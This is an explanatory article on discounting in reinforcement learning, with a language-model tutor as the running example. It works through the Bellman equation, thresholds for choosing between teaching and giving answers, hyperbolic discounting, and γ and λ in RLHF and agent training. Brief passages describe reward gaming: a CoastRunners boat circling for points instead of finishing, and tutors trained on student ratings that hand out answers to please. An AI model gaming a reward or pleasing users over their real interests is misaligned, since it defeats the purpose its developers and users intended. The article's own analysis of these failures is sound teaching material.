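# Discounting and delayed payoff: when a trained model gives up immediate reward for later outcomes

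## What does it mean that value is immediate reward plus discounted future value?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Many of its problems are hard because rewards can be delayed. An action that earns little now may lead to large rewards later, which an action that earns more now could rule out. To compare these actions, an algorithm needs one number that counts both immediate and future rewards. The usual choice is value, which is the immediate reward plus a discount factor between 0 and 1 times the value of the next situation.

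Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. A person can rate a reply as soon as it appears, before anyone knows what it led to, so it matters how heavily training weights later outcomes.

### A tutoring session as a decision problem

A language model is tutoring a student in algebra, and the student gets stuck and asks for the answer. The tutor can give the answer, which will probably please the student, or give a hint, which may irritate the student now but help in a later test. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the vocabulary for problems like this in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

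The *state* is the situation in which the tutor has to choose, which here is the conversation so far, including the student's attempts and mistakes. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A transcript meets that requirement only roughly, since it leaves out how tired the student is and what last week's lesson covered. An *action* is one reply. The *reward* is a number that follows the action, perhaps the student's rating of the reply or a test mark. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, which here is the trained model. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward, and nothing after it ends is counted.

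A designer has to decide where the episode ends and what earns reward. If the episode ends when the student closes the window, next week's test has no effect on training, whatever the discount factor. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for every hint could keep giving hints without ever bringing the student to a solution.

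### From the return to the Bellman equation

Number the steps from 0 and write r₀ for the reward that follows the current action, r₁ for the one after that, and so on. The *return* is the sum of all these rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the tutor gives three hints, which the student rates 1, 2 and 2 out of 5, and the student then earns 10 points on a test. With γ = 0.9, the return at the first hint is 1 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 11.71, most of which comes from the test. With γ = 0.5, the return falls to 3.75, of which 1.25 comes from the test. With γ = 0, the return is just the first rating, 1.

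Every term after r₀ contains at least one γ. Taking that γ outside a bracket gives

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = r₀ + γG′

where G′ is the return counted from the next step. In the example the return from the second hint onward is 11.9, and 1 + 0.9 × 11.9 is again 11.71.

No tutor can be sure how a student will react, so the theory works with averages. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Averaging both sides of the equation above produces the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

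V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the replies the policy might pick and over the student's possible reactions. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r|s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′ with reward r. In full, the equation is then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r|s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

V(s′) can stand in for all future reward only because the state s′ is required to include everything from the past that affects that reward.

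A state's value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an example on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9 and a policy that moves in random directions. One square gives a reward of 10 but then moves the learner near the edge of the grid, where bumping into the boundary gives a reward of −1, so the square's value is only 8.8. Another square gives a reward of 5 and leads to a better position, so its value is 5.3.

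For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices: V\*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV\*(s′)]. A tutor with the correct V\* would not need to plan a lesson. It could choose the reply with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. This one-step choice is optimal over the long run because V\* already includes the later consequences.

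### Learning about a distant reward one step at a time

The Bellman equation links each state only to the states that can directly follow it. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimate for one state as soon as it reaches the next, without waiting for the episode to end. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, demonstrates this with tic-tac-toe. The program keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from every board position. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. After each move that it judges best, the program shifts its estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards its estimate for the later one. It also makes occasional random moves to try something new, but learns nothing from those moves themselves. Over many games, the updates carry results from final positions back to openings. The program can learn to set traps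 several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent without searching through sequences of future moves.

With rewards and discounting included, the target of each shift is r + γV(s′). In the tutoring example, suppose that γ = 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and every session runs identically. For simplicity, suppose also that the algorithm replaces the old estimate completely with the new target. The estimates then develop as follows.

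| After session | First hint | Second hint | Third hint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 11.9 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 11.71 | 11.9 | 11 | 10 |

Each session carries the 10 points one step further back, and the estimate for the first hint reaches its true value in the fourth session. Until then, the algorithm badly underestimates the first hint, and a policy that acted on those estimates might drop hints before their benefit showed up.

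This is one approach to *credit assignment*, the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Kaelbling (1996), in *Delayed Reward*, describes this as difficult because a learner may take a long sequence of actions with hardly any reward before it reaches a state with a high one. A cruder approach is to wait for the final result and credit everything that preceded it. *Introduction* points out that when whole policies are judged this way, every move gets credit after a win, whether or not it contributed. For example, a student may pass a test entirely because of the second hint, but this approach would credit every hint.

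### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Small differences in γ compound over many steps.

| γ | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 step |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 100 steps |
| 1 | 1 | none |

With γ = 0, training is *myopic*, meaning that it optimises only the current step's reward. If every step gives a reward of 1 forever, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, so the return equals that of ten undiscounted rewards. The horizon is a rule of thumb rather than a cutoff, since a little over a third of that return still comes from rewards after the tenth step, and a large enough reward that late can outweigh a small one now.

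A step is one decision, of whatever length, so interpreting a discount factor requires knowing what counts as a step. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about a hundred replies if each reply is a step, but only about a hundred words if each word is a step.

Discounting makes it possible to compare policies when an interaction never ends. Without it, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have infinite totals, so the totals can't be used to tell which is better. Any γ below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded. If every episode is certain to end, this problem doesn't arise and γ = 1 is a legitimate setting.

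The discount factor can also represent the chance that the interaction continues. Suppose the student stays after each reply with probability 0.9, regardless of what happened before. A reward ten steps ahead then arrives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is the same weight it gets under a discount factor of 0.9. The expected total of undiscounted rewards therefore equals the discounted return, and the average session lasts ten replies.

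*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) contains an early relative of the reading of γ as a survival probability. The owner of two gold mines has one delicate machine. Each use either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or wrecks the machine for good, and the odds differ between the mines. In Bellman's equation, the probability of survival multiplies both today's gold and the value of carrying on, because a machine that breaks brings up nothing that day, whereas γ multiplies only the future value. Tutoring is probably like the gold mines in that the odds of continuing depend on the action chosen, since an irritating hint may itself drive the student away. A constant γ cannot capture that dependence, so the designer has to include the student's departure among the possible next states, with a value of zero.

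### From Samuelson to reinforcement learning

Economists were weighing present against future long before computers did. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, start their history with the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 counted the uncertainty of life among the reasons people fail to save; sailors and soldiers, he observed, were prodigals. A century later Paul Samuelson compressed Rae's motives and several others into a single number. His five-page article of 1937 led to the discounted-utility model, in which a person's satisfaction k periods ahead has the weight (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ. Economists call ρ the discount rate, and γ corresponds to 1/(1+ρ), so a rate of 5% per period gives a γ of about 0.95. (Sutton and Barto, confusingly, use "discount rate" for γ itself.)

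Samuelson doubted that the formula described how people think, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that they maximise such a sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that he mainly wanted to measure utility and needed choices over time only to do so. The model still became the standard one in economics. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, not to any evidence that people behave that way.

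A constant discount rate keeps preferences consistent over time, which matters for reinforcement learning. In Fievet's illustration, someone indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 in six. The passage of time alone never reverses a preference, so a plan that was best at the start remains best later. The Bellman recursion depends on the same regularity. When weights shrink by the same factor at every step, the rewards after the first form a scaled copy of the original sum, so V can appear on both sides of the equation. Economists often describe people's choices with hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and more slowly afterwards. Removing the first term of such a sum leaves a different pattern of weights, so the simple recursion fails.

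Bellman came to the recursion because there are too many possible plans to compare one by one. A tutor with two options at each of twenty replies faces more than a million sequences. Bellman's "principle of optimality" avoids listing them: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it produced. It is then enough to have a rule that gives one decision for each state. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applies this idea to a problem that arose from replacing worn equipment. Its recursion adds the immediate payoff to the expected value of the next state, with no discount factor. Bellman fixed the number of stages at N and proved that, under certain conditions, the best total grows in proportion to N. Policies can then be compared over the long run by their average payoff per stage. The recursion therefore doesn't require discounting,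 which is only one way to handle an interaction without end.

Solving Bellman's equation exactly requires full knowledge of how the world responds to each action, and a lot of computation. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of its day. Reinforcement learning adopted the framework and added methods for finding approximate solutions from incomplete information. In the 1990s, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program combined the step-by-step update from the tic-tac-toe example with a neural network, which let it apply what it had learned from some positions to similar ones it hadn't seen. The program eventually played better than the best human players.

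### The discount factor and patience

An engineer chooses γ as part of the training objective, and the algorithm uses it to compute returns during training. The finished model is a policy that turns a conversation into a reply, and it need not contain γ. A trained model is patient if, across a range of situations, it accepts less satisfaction now for a better outcome later.

The discount factor alone does not determine whether a model's behavior serves later outcomes. A tutor trained with γ = 0 on ratings from experienced teachers who mark good hints highly should learn to give hints, although training never counted a later reward. Another tutor, trained with γ = 0.99 on students' ratings in sessions that stop before any test, may well hand over answers, because the rewards do not measure what the student learned.

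Economists observe people's choices and have to infer the discount rate behind them. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in the resulting estimates, which they attribute partly to differences in method and partly to the assumption that one rate can represent many different considerations. They use *time discounting* for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and *time preference* only for the wish to have satisfaction sooner. A γ that accounts for the chance of the student leaving is therefore a form of time discounting, but it doesn't imply time preference. Fievet notes that the same choices over time can also fit several discount rates if the assumed utility function changes with the rate. For a trained model, the engineer can look up γ, but how far the model's choices follow from it is an open question.

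## At what point does it pay to teach instead of giving the answer?

In the simplest case, a tutor chooses between a reward r now and a larger reward R after k steps, and the choice affects nothing else. The later reward is worth γᵏR today. Waiting wins when γᵏR is greater than r, which is the same as

γ > (r/R)^(1/k)

If giving the answer earns 1 now and teaching earns 2 after ten turns, the threshold is 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.70 today, so training favours the answer. With γ = 0.95 it is worth 1.20 and training favours teaching. Other sizes and delays give these thresholds:

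| R as a multiple of r | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.977 |

A larger reward can't easily make up for a long delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward must be about 2.9 times as large to justify waiting ten steps, and about 38,000 times as large to justify waiting a hundred.

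*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019, marked as work in progress) shows that the same formula applies to a choice between two lasting rewards. A learner can stay put and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying is worth more exactly when ε > γᴴ. To be sure of choosing a high enough γ, a designer has to know H and both rewards. If one of these is unknown, then for any γ the designer picks, some problem consistent with the other two requires a higher γ.

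Denis also ran an experiment with γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold, which was about 0.847. The learning algorithm chose the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion samples in each. With γ = 0.85, it found the larger reward every time. Close to the threshold, the two policies are worth almost the same, so a small error in the estimates can change which one the algorithm chooses.

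### A tutor with a series of problems

A student who has learned a method can use it again, so the benefit of teaching repeats. Suppose a tutor that gives answers earns a reward of 0.8 per problem. A tutor that teaches earns 0.3 on each of the first three problems, while the student struggles, and 1.0 on each later one. Teaching then earns 0.5 less than giving answers on each of the first three problems and 0.2 more on each one after that. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate exactly when teaching is the better choice.

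If the problems never end, giving answers is worth 0.8/(1−γ), and teaching is worth 0.3(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that teaching wins when

0.3 + 0.7γ³ > 0.8

or γ > (5/7)^(1/3), about 0.894. At γ = 0.9 teaching wins narrowly, by 8.10 to 8.

The threshold falls as the student makes progress. After one lesson, only two problems remain on which teaching earns less than giving the answer, and the threshold is (5/7)^(1/2), or 0.845. After two lessons it is 5/7, or 0.714. A tutor trained to the optimum with γ = 0.85 would give answers to every new student but would teach a student who had already had one lesson elsewhere.

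Now suppose that the episode has a fixed number of problems, n, and that γ = 1. Giving answers earns 0.8n and teaching earns n − 2.1. With ten problems, answers win by 8.0 to 7.9. With eleven, teaching wins by 8.9 to 8.8. In an episode of one problem teaching loses by 0.3 to 0.8 at every γ, because there is no later reward to discount. If the episode is fixed and γ is below 1, the two effects combine:

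| Problems in the episode | Teaching wins when γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | no value, even γ = 1 |
| 11 | 0.988 |
| 15 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.913 |
| 50 | 0.894 |
| endless | 0.894 |

Sessions of varying length give a different result from fixed ones with the same average. If the student stays after each problem with probability 0.9, the average session lasts ten problems, yet teaching comes out ahead, 8.10 to 8, with γ = 1. This is because teaching gains enough in the sessions that run much longer than ten problems to outweigh its losses in the short ones. The margin is small enough that adding a discount factor of 0.99, which lowers the combined factor to 0.891, puts giving answers ahead again.

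### Reward, discount factor and episode length

Whether teaching is a better policy than giving answers depends on what earns reward, the discount factor, and the length of the episode. In the first row below, teaching is better. Each of the other rows changes one of these settings, which is enough to make giving answers better.

| What earns reward | γ | Episode | Giving answers | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
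| As in the example | 0.95 | endless | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| As in the example | 0.85 | endless | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| As in the example | 0.95 | 10 problems | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Satisfaction only | 0.95 | endless | 16.0 | 6.0 |

In the last row, the reward is the student's rating, and students give 0.3 to every problem they must solve themselves, even after they have become good at it. No discount factor can make teaching earn more than giving the answer here, because γ only changes how much each reward counts, and the student's improvement never raises the reward. Raising γ to 0.99 widens the gap, to 80 for giving the answer and 30 for teaching. At least one trained tutor has lost a behaviour because its benefit came only after the episode ended.

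Changing the reward can also make a high γ unnecessary. Suppose the only reward is a mark on a test after the third problem, 1 for a student who had lessons and 0 for one who received answers. Teaching then has the higher discounted return at every γ above 0.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the reward function or the discount factor is at fault. OpenAI trained a policy on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the boat drove in circles collecting rewards instead of racing to the finish. OpenAI presents this as an example of a faulty reward function. Denis suggests that the discount factor, γ, may have been too low for a distant finish to count. If so, raising γ would help, but only if finishing earned enough reward to outweigh the reward from circling.

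### Is there a discount factor that is always high enough?

Since a low γ can rule out teaching, a designer might set γ very close to 1. A theorem David Blackwell proved in 1962 gives this some support. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy, called *Blackwell optimal*, is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite problem also has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. The ranking of these policies therefore changes at only finitely many values of γ and stays the same above the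 last one. In the endless tutoring example, that last value is 0.894, and teaching is Blackwell optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy earns the highest long-run average reward per step. But a policy with the highest average isn't always Blackwell optimal, because what happens only for a limited time doesn't affect the long-run average. A tutor that gave answers for the first thousand problems and then started teaching would still have a long-run average of 1.0 per problem.

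Below the threshold, raising γ can make the choice worse. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one option gives an immediate reward of 1. Another gives nothing at first, then a reward of 6, then a loss of 8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². The immediate reward is better when γ is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the second option is better, because γ is large enough for the 6 to matter but small enough to discount most of the later loss. Above 1/2 the immediate reward is better again. A tutor could face a choice like this if a memorised trick got the student through the next problem but caused confusion in the one after. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best action can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises. The repeated-problem example has a single threshold because all the losses from teaching come before the gains.

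In Blackwell's theorem, the threshold for γ depends on the problem, so no single value works for every problem. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a safe value of γ from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the numbers involved. This value has to cover the worst case, so it can be far closer to 1 than a particular problem requires. The tutoring example has four states (zero, one, two or three lessons completed) and rewards in tenths. For a problem of that size, the formula requires γ to be within roughly 10⁻⁹¹ of 1, although any value above 0.894 would work in the example.

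### Keeping to a plan

A tutor may plan to teach but then give the answer when the student gets stuck. The passage of time alone can cause this change under hyperbolic discounting, but not under constant discounting (also called geometric or exponential). Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+κt), where a larger κ makes the weight fall more steeply at first.

Suppose the student will reach a hard problem in ten turns. The tutor can then either give the answer for an immediate reward of 1 or give hints for a reward of 2 three turns later. The table shows the value of each option ten turns before the problem and when the student reaches it.

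| Weights | Ten turns before: answer / hints | At the problem: answer / hints |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 1 / 1.46 |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.028 / 0.019 | 1 / 0.69 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 1 / 0.50 |

With γ = 0.9, hints are worth more than the answer both ten turns ahead and when the problem arrives. With γ = 0.7, the answer is worth more at both times. The ten turns of waiting multiply both values by the same factor, so they can't change which is higher. With hyperbolic weights, hints are worth more from ten turns away, but the answer is worth more once the problem arrives. This is because the three extra turns reduce the weight only from 1/11 to 1/14 when viewed from ten turns away, but from 1 to 1/4 at the problem itself.

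People reverse their preferences in this way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Researchers have also given language models choices between sooner and later rewards.

A reversal partway through a plan can leave an agent worse off than if it had never started. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising and enjoying the benefits are together worth −16 + 15 = −1, so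 the agent goes home, having received only the −1 from buying. With a constant discount factor γ, buying is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.590, and exercising is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.533, so an agent that buys will also exercise.

When a reward's weight depends only on its delay, only constant discounting rules out such reversals, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. If a larger reward comes one step after a smaller one, the preference between them is sure to stay the same as both come closer only if the later reward's weight is always the same fraction, γ, of the earlier one's. The weights are then 1, γ, γ² and so on.

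A fixed look-ahead, which gives full weight to the next few steps and none to anything beyond, breaks this rule. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. If the learner always considers only the current step and the next one, it plans to wait one step and then collect. At the next step, waiting one more step looks better, so it never collects anything. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to wait two steps and collect 3/4, and this plan is still the best at each later step.

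A tutor could fail in the same way if its designer scored each reply by the next two turns of conversation. An episode with a fixed end avoids this because the end doesn't move as the session goes on. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often use a fixed look-ahead and that this seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing with delay.

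Discount weights that fall steeply at first and then more slowly can still make sense when the risk of losing a later reward is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that the expected risk can fall over time. Suppose half of all students stay after each turn with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.5. A new student stays for a second turn with probability 0.725. A student who has stayed through five turns is probably from the first group, and the chance of one more turn is about 0.93. A tutor that updates its estimate this way keeps to its plan, because its later weights are the original ones rescaled. If it instead went back to the new-student weights at every turn, it could reverse its choice.

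Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, showed that a system can act on approximately hyperbolic weights and still learn through standard step-by-step updates. They also found that learning values for several horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong reinforcement-learning system, even without hyperbolic discounting.

### Does rational choice require a constant discount factor?

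Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on delay. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what rational choice requires if the discount may also depend on the situation and the action. Pitis starts from preferences between *prospects*, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The preferences have to satisfy seven axioms:

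1. *Asymmetry.* Someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
2. *Negative transitivity.* Someone who does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, does not prefer A to C.
3. *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
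5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* Two policies that lead to the same course of events are equally good, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
6. *Dynamic consistency.* Plans for what to do after an action have the same ranking just before the action as just after it, while its outcome is still unknown.
7. *Horizon continuity.* Following one policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility ever closer to that of never switching.

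The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they make it possible to assign each prospect a number, its utility U. Dynamic consistency then requires the utilities before and after an action to rank all later plans, and all gambles between them, in the same order. Two utility scales can do that only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For action a in state s, followed by policy Π, this gives

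U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiplier Γ as the discount factor. This is the Bellman equation, except that the axioms allow Γ to vary with the state and action.

Pitis gives an example that no constant γ can represent. A walker follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, going all the way down at once is worth 70, and doing so after one more step is worth 60.

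With γ = 0.9, these numbers imply a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for a step on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for a step on the high path. Staying forever would be worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one, although the walker prefers the high path. Every γ below 1 produces the same wrong order. If the discount factor can vary, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. These values reproduce all the original numbers.

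The axioms allow Γ to exceed 1 in places, as long as there is net discounting in the long run. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein limited it to 1 because they required every conceivable sequence of events to have bounded utility. Pitis objects that some sequences can never occur, such as a chess game in which the same pawn repeatedly makes its opening move, and that a rational chooser doesn't need preferences about them.

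A constant γ is still enough to describe the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for any 0 ≤ γ < 1, some set of rewards gives the optimal policy exactly its true utility. In the tutoring example with γ = 0.9, teaching from the start is worth 8.103, while giving one answer and then teaching is worth 8.093. A designer could use these two numbers as the rewards for the first reply and train with γ = 0. But the designer would need to know these long-run values beforehand, and finding them is usually the purpose of training. Imperfect policies can also be ranked wrongly, as they are for the walker, which matters because a trained model may never reach the optimal policy.

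For a tutor, a varying discount factor most naturally represents the chance that a student leaves. If γ = 1 and the student stays with probability 0.97 after each problem, whatever the tutor does, teaching is worth 31.3 and giving answers is worth 26.7. If the three early lessons are frustrating enough to lower that probability to 0.9 on those problems, teaching is worth only 25.1, less than giving answers. Treating departure as a possible next state gives the same values, so this case doesn't need Pitis's result in its full generality.

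*AdaGamma* (2026) continues the work on varying discount factors by making the discount depend on the state. Pitis's argument is purely theoretical and does not show whether a varying factor helps in practice. It also offers no way to measure Γ for a real tutor, since Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between whole prospects.

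## What discount factor are language models trained with?

Nearly all frameworks for training language models use γ = 1, which means no discounting, and researchers rarely try other values, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The survey covers published methods, so it doesn't establish which settings companies use for their commercial models.

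In these frameworks a step is usually one *token*, a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because every episode ends, the total reward stays finite without discounting.

The only reward usually comes at the end, such as a score for the whole reply or a 1 for a correct answer. With γ = 1, every token of a correct reply has a return of 1, whether the reply has 50 tokens or 5,000. With γ = 0.999 per token, the return at the first token would be 0.95 for the short reply and 0.007 for the long one.

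Training with γ = 1 can still favor short replies. Yang and colleagues describe several methods that keep γ = 1 and control length through the reward. One gives no reward to any reply over a token limit and lowers that limit as training proceeds. Another deducts more from the reward the further a reply runs past a threshold.

### Episodes that end before the user responds

With γ = 1, a reward at the end of an episode counts in full at the beginning, but training ignores any reward that comes after the episode ends. The end of the episode therefore determines how delayed a reward can be and still affect training.

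In standard RLHF, the episode ends with the model's reply, before the user can respond. Yang and colleagues date the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022. People compared replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learned to predict which ones they preferred. OpenAI then trained the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. A prompt could contain earlier conversation, but the reward depended only on the next reply.

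A tutor trained this way gets equal credit for every token of a hint but none for what the student does with it. Training is therefore myopic across replies, even though γ = 1 across the tokens within each reply. The reward reflects later consequences only if the people comparing replies predict them, as the experienced teachers in the earlier example did.

Developers use longer episodes to train *agents*, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running code or searching the web. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) provides training environments in which an episode can last more than 100 turns. With γ = 1, the reward for success on the last turn counts in full toward the first turn. But a programming agent whose episode ends when its code passes the tests gets no reward for code that is easy to maintain a month later.

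### Tokens, turns and whole interactions

Suppose a tutoring session has ten turns of 200 tokens each and one reward at the end. A discount factor per token then shrinks the reward far more than the same factor per turn:

| Discount factor | Share of the final reward that counts at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.99 per token | about 2 billionths |
| 0.999 per token | 13.5% |
| 0.99 per turn | 90% |

To match a factor of 0.99 per turn, a per-token factor would have to be about 0.99995.

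The unit also determines what discounting discourages. A 400-token explanation delays the final reward eight times as much as a 50-token hint if discounting is per token, but by the same amount if it is per turn. Under per-turn discounting, a tutor could avoid most of the discount by putting a whole lesson into one long reply, although a student might learn more from answering questions along the way.

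Liu and colleagues distinguish three choices for what counts as one action. If each token is an action, an episode has thousands of steps, and it is hard to decide how much reward each one should get. Successful training of this kind usually gives one reward at the end and sets the discount factor γ to 1. If each reply is an action, a single-reply episode has one step, so γ has no effect. In a longer conversation, treating each reply as an action allows a reward for every turn and any value of γ.

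A developer can also treat the whole interaction as one action and then use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every turn of an attempt gets the same advantage, and γ is effectively fixed at 1 because there are no later actions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn problems but fell behind on a number-guessing game and on Sudoku, where useful rewards arrive at every turn.

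### How λ differs from γ

Many training reports also give a value for λ, which is easy to confuse with the discount factor because both are numbers between 0 and 1 that shrink the influence of later steps. It appears in *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO learns a value estimate V alongside the policy and uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The error in the estimate at one step is

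δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the estimated advantage of the action at that step is

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate reward and V for the next state. With λ = 1, the values of later states cancel out, which leaves the observed return minus V(sₜ).

In the earlier session, the three hints are rated 1, 2 and 2, the test is worth 10, and γ = 0.9. If every value estimate is still 0, the first hint's advantage is 1 with λ = 0, about 3.2 with λ = 0.5, and 11.71 with λ = 1. Once the estimates are correct, the advantage is 0 for any λ, because the session is predictable and every error is 0. γ alone sets how much the test counts, while λ affects how quickly and reliably the model learns this. Raising λ makes the advantage depend less on value estimates, which may be wrong, and more on individual outcomes, which may be due to chance.

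*Back to the Definition* (2026) varies γ and λ separately for agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the score from 95.6 to 96.9 in ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 in WebShop. Scores did not rise consistently with λ, whose best value was 0.95 in ALFWorld and 0.8 in WebShop.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses one λ between turns and another between the tokens within a turn. In tests on search tasks, reducing the λ between turns to 0.60 lowered performance, probably because too little credit reached earlier turns. Giving all tokens in a turn the same advantage beat standard token-by-token PPO on all six measures. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

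### Why discounting makes a model finish sooner

When the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the choice between a short attempt and a longer one is the earlier choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, with probabilities of success in place of the rewards. If n extra steps raise the probability from p₁ to p₂, they are worth taking only when

p₂/p₁ > 1/γⁿ

With γ = 0.95, ten extra steps are worth taking only if they multiply the probability of success by at least 1.67, for example by raising it from 50% to 84%. With γ = 0.99, an increase from 50% to 56% is enough. With γ = 1, any increase is enough, and extra steps that don't change the probability don't reduce the expected return.

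This pressure exists only if the model can bring the reward forward. If a tutor's reward comes as soon as the student enters a correct answer, discounting favours giving the answer away. Discounting doesn't favour one policy over another if the reward comes at a fixed point, as in the earlier example of a test after the third problem.

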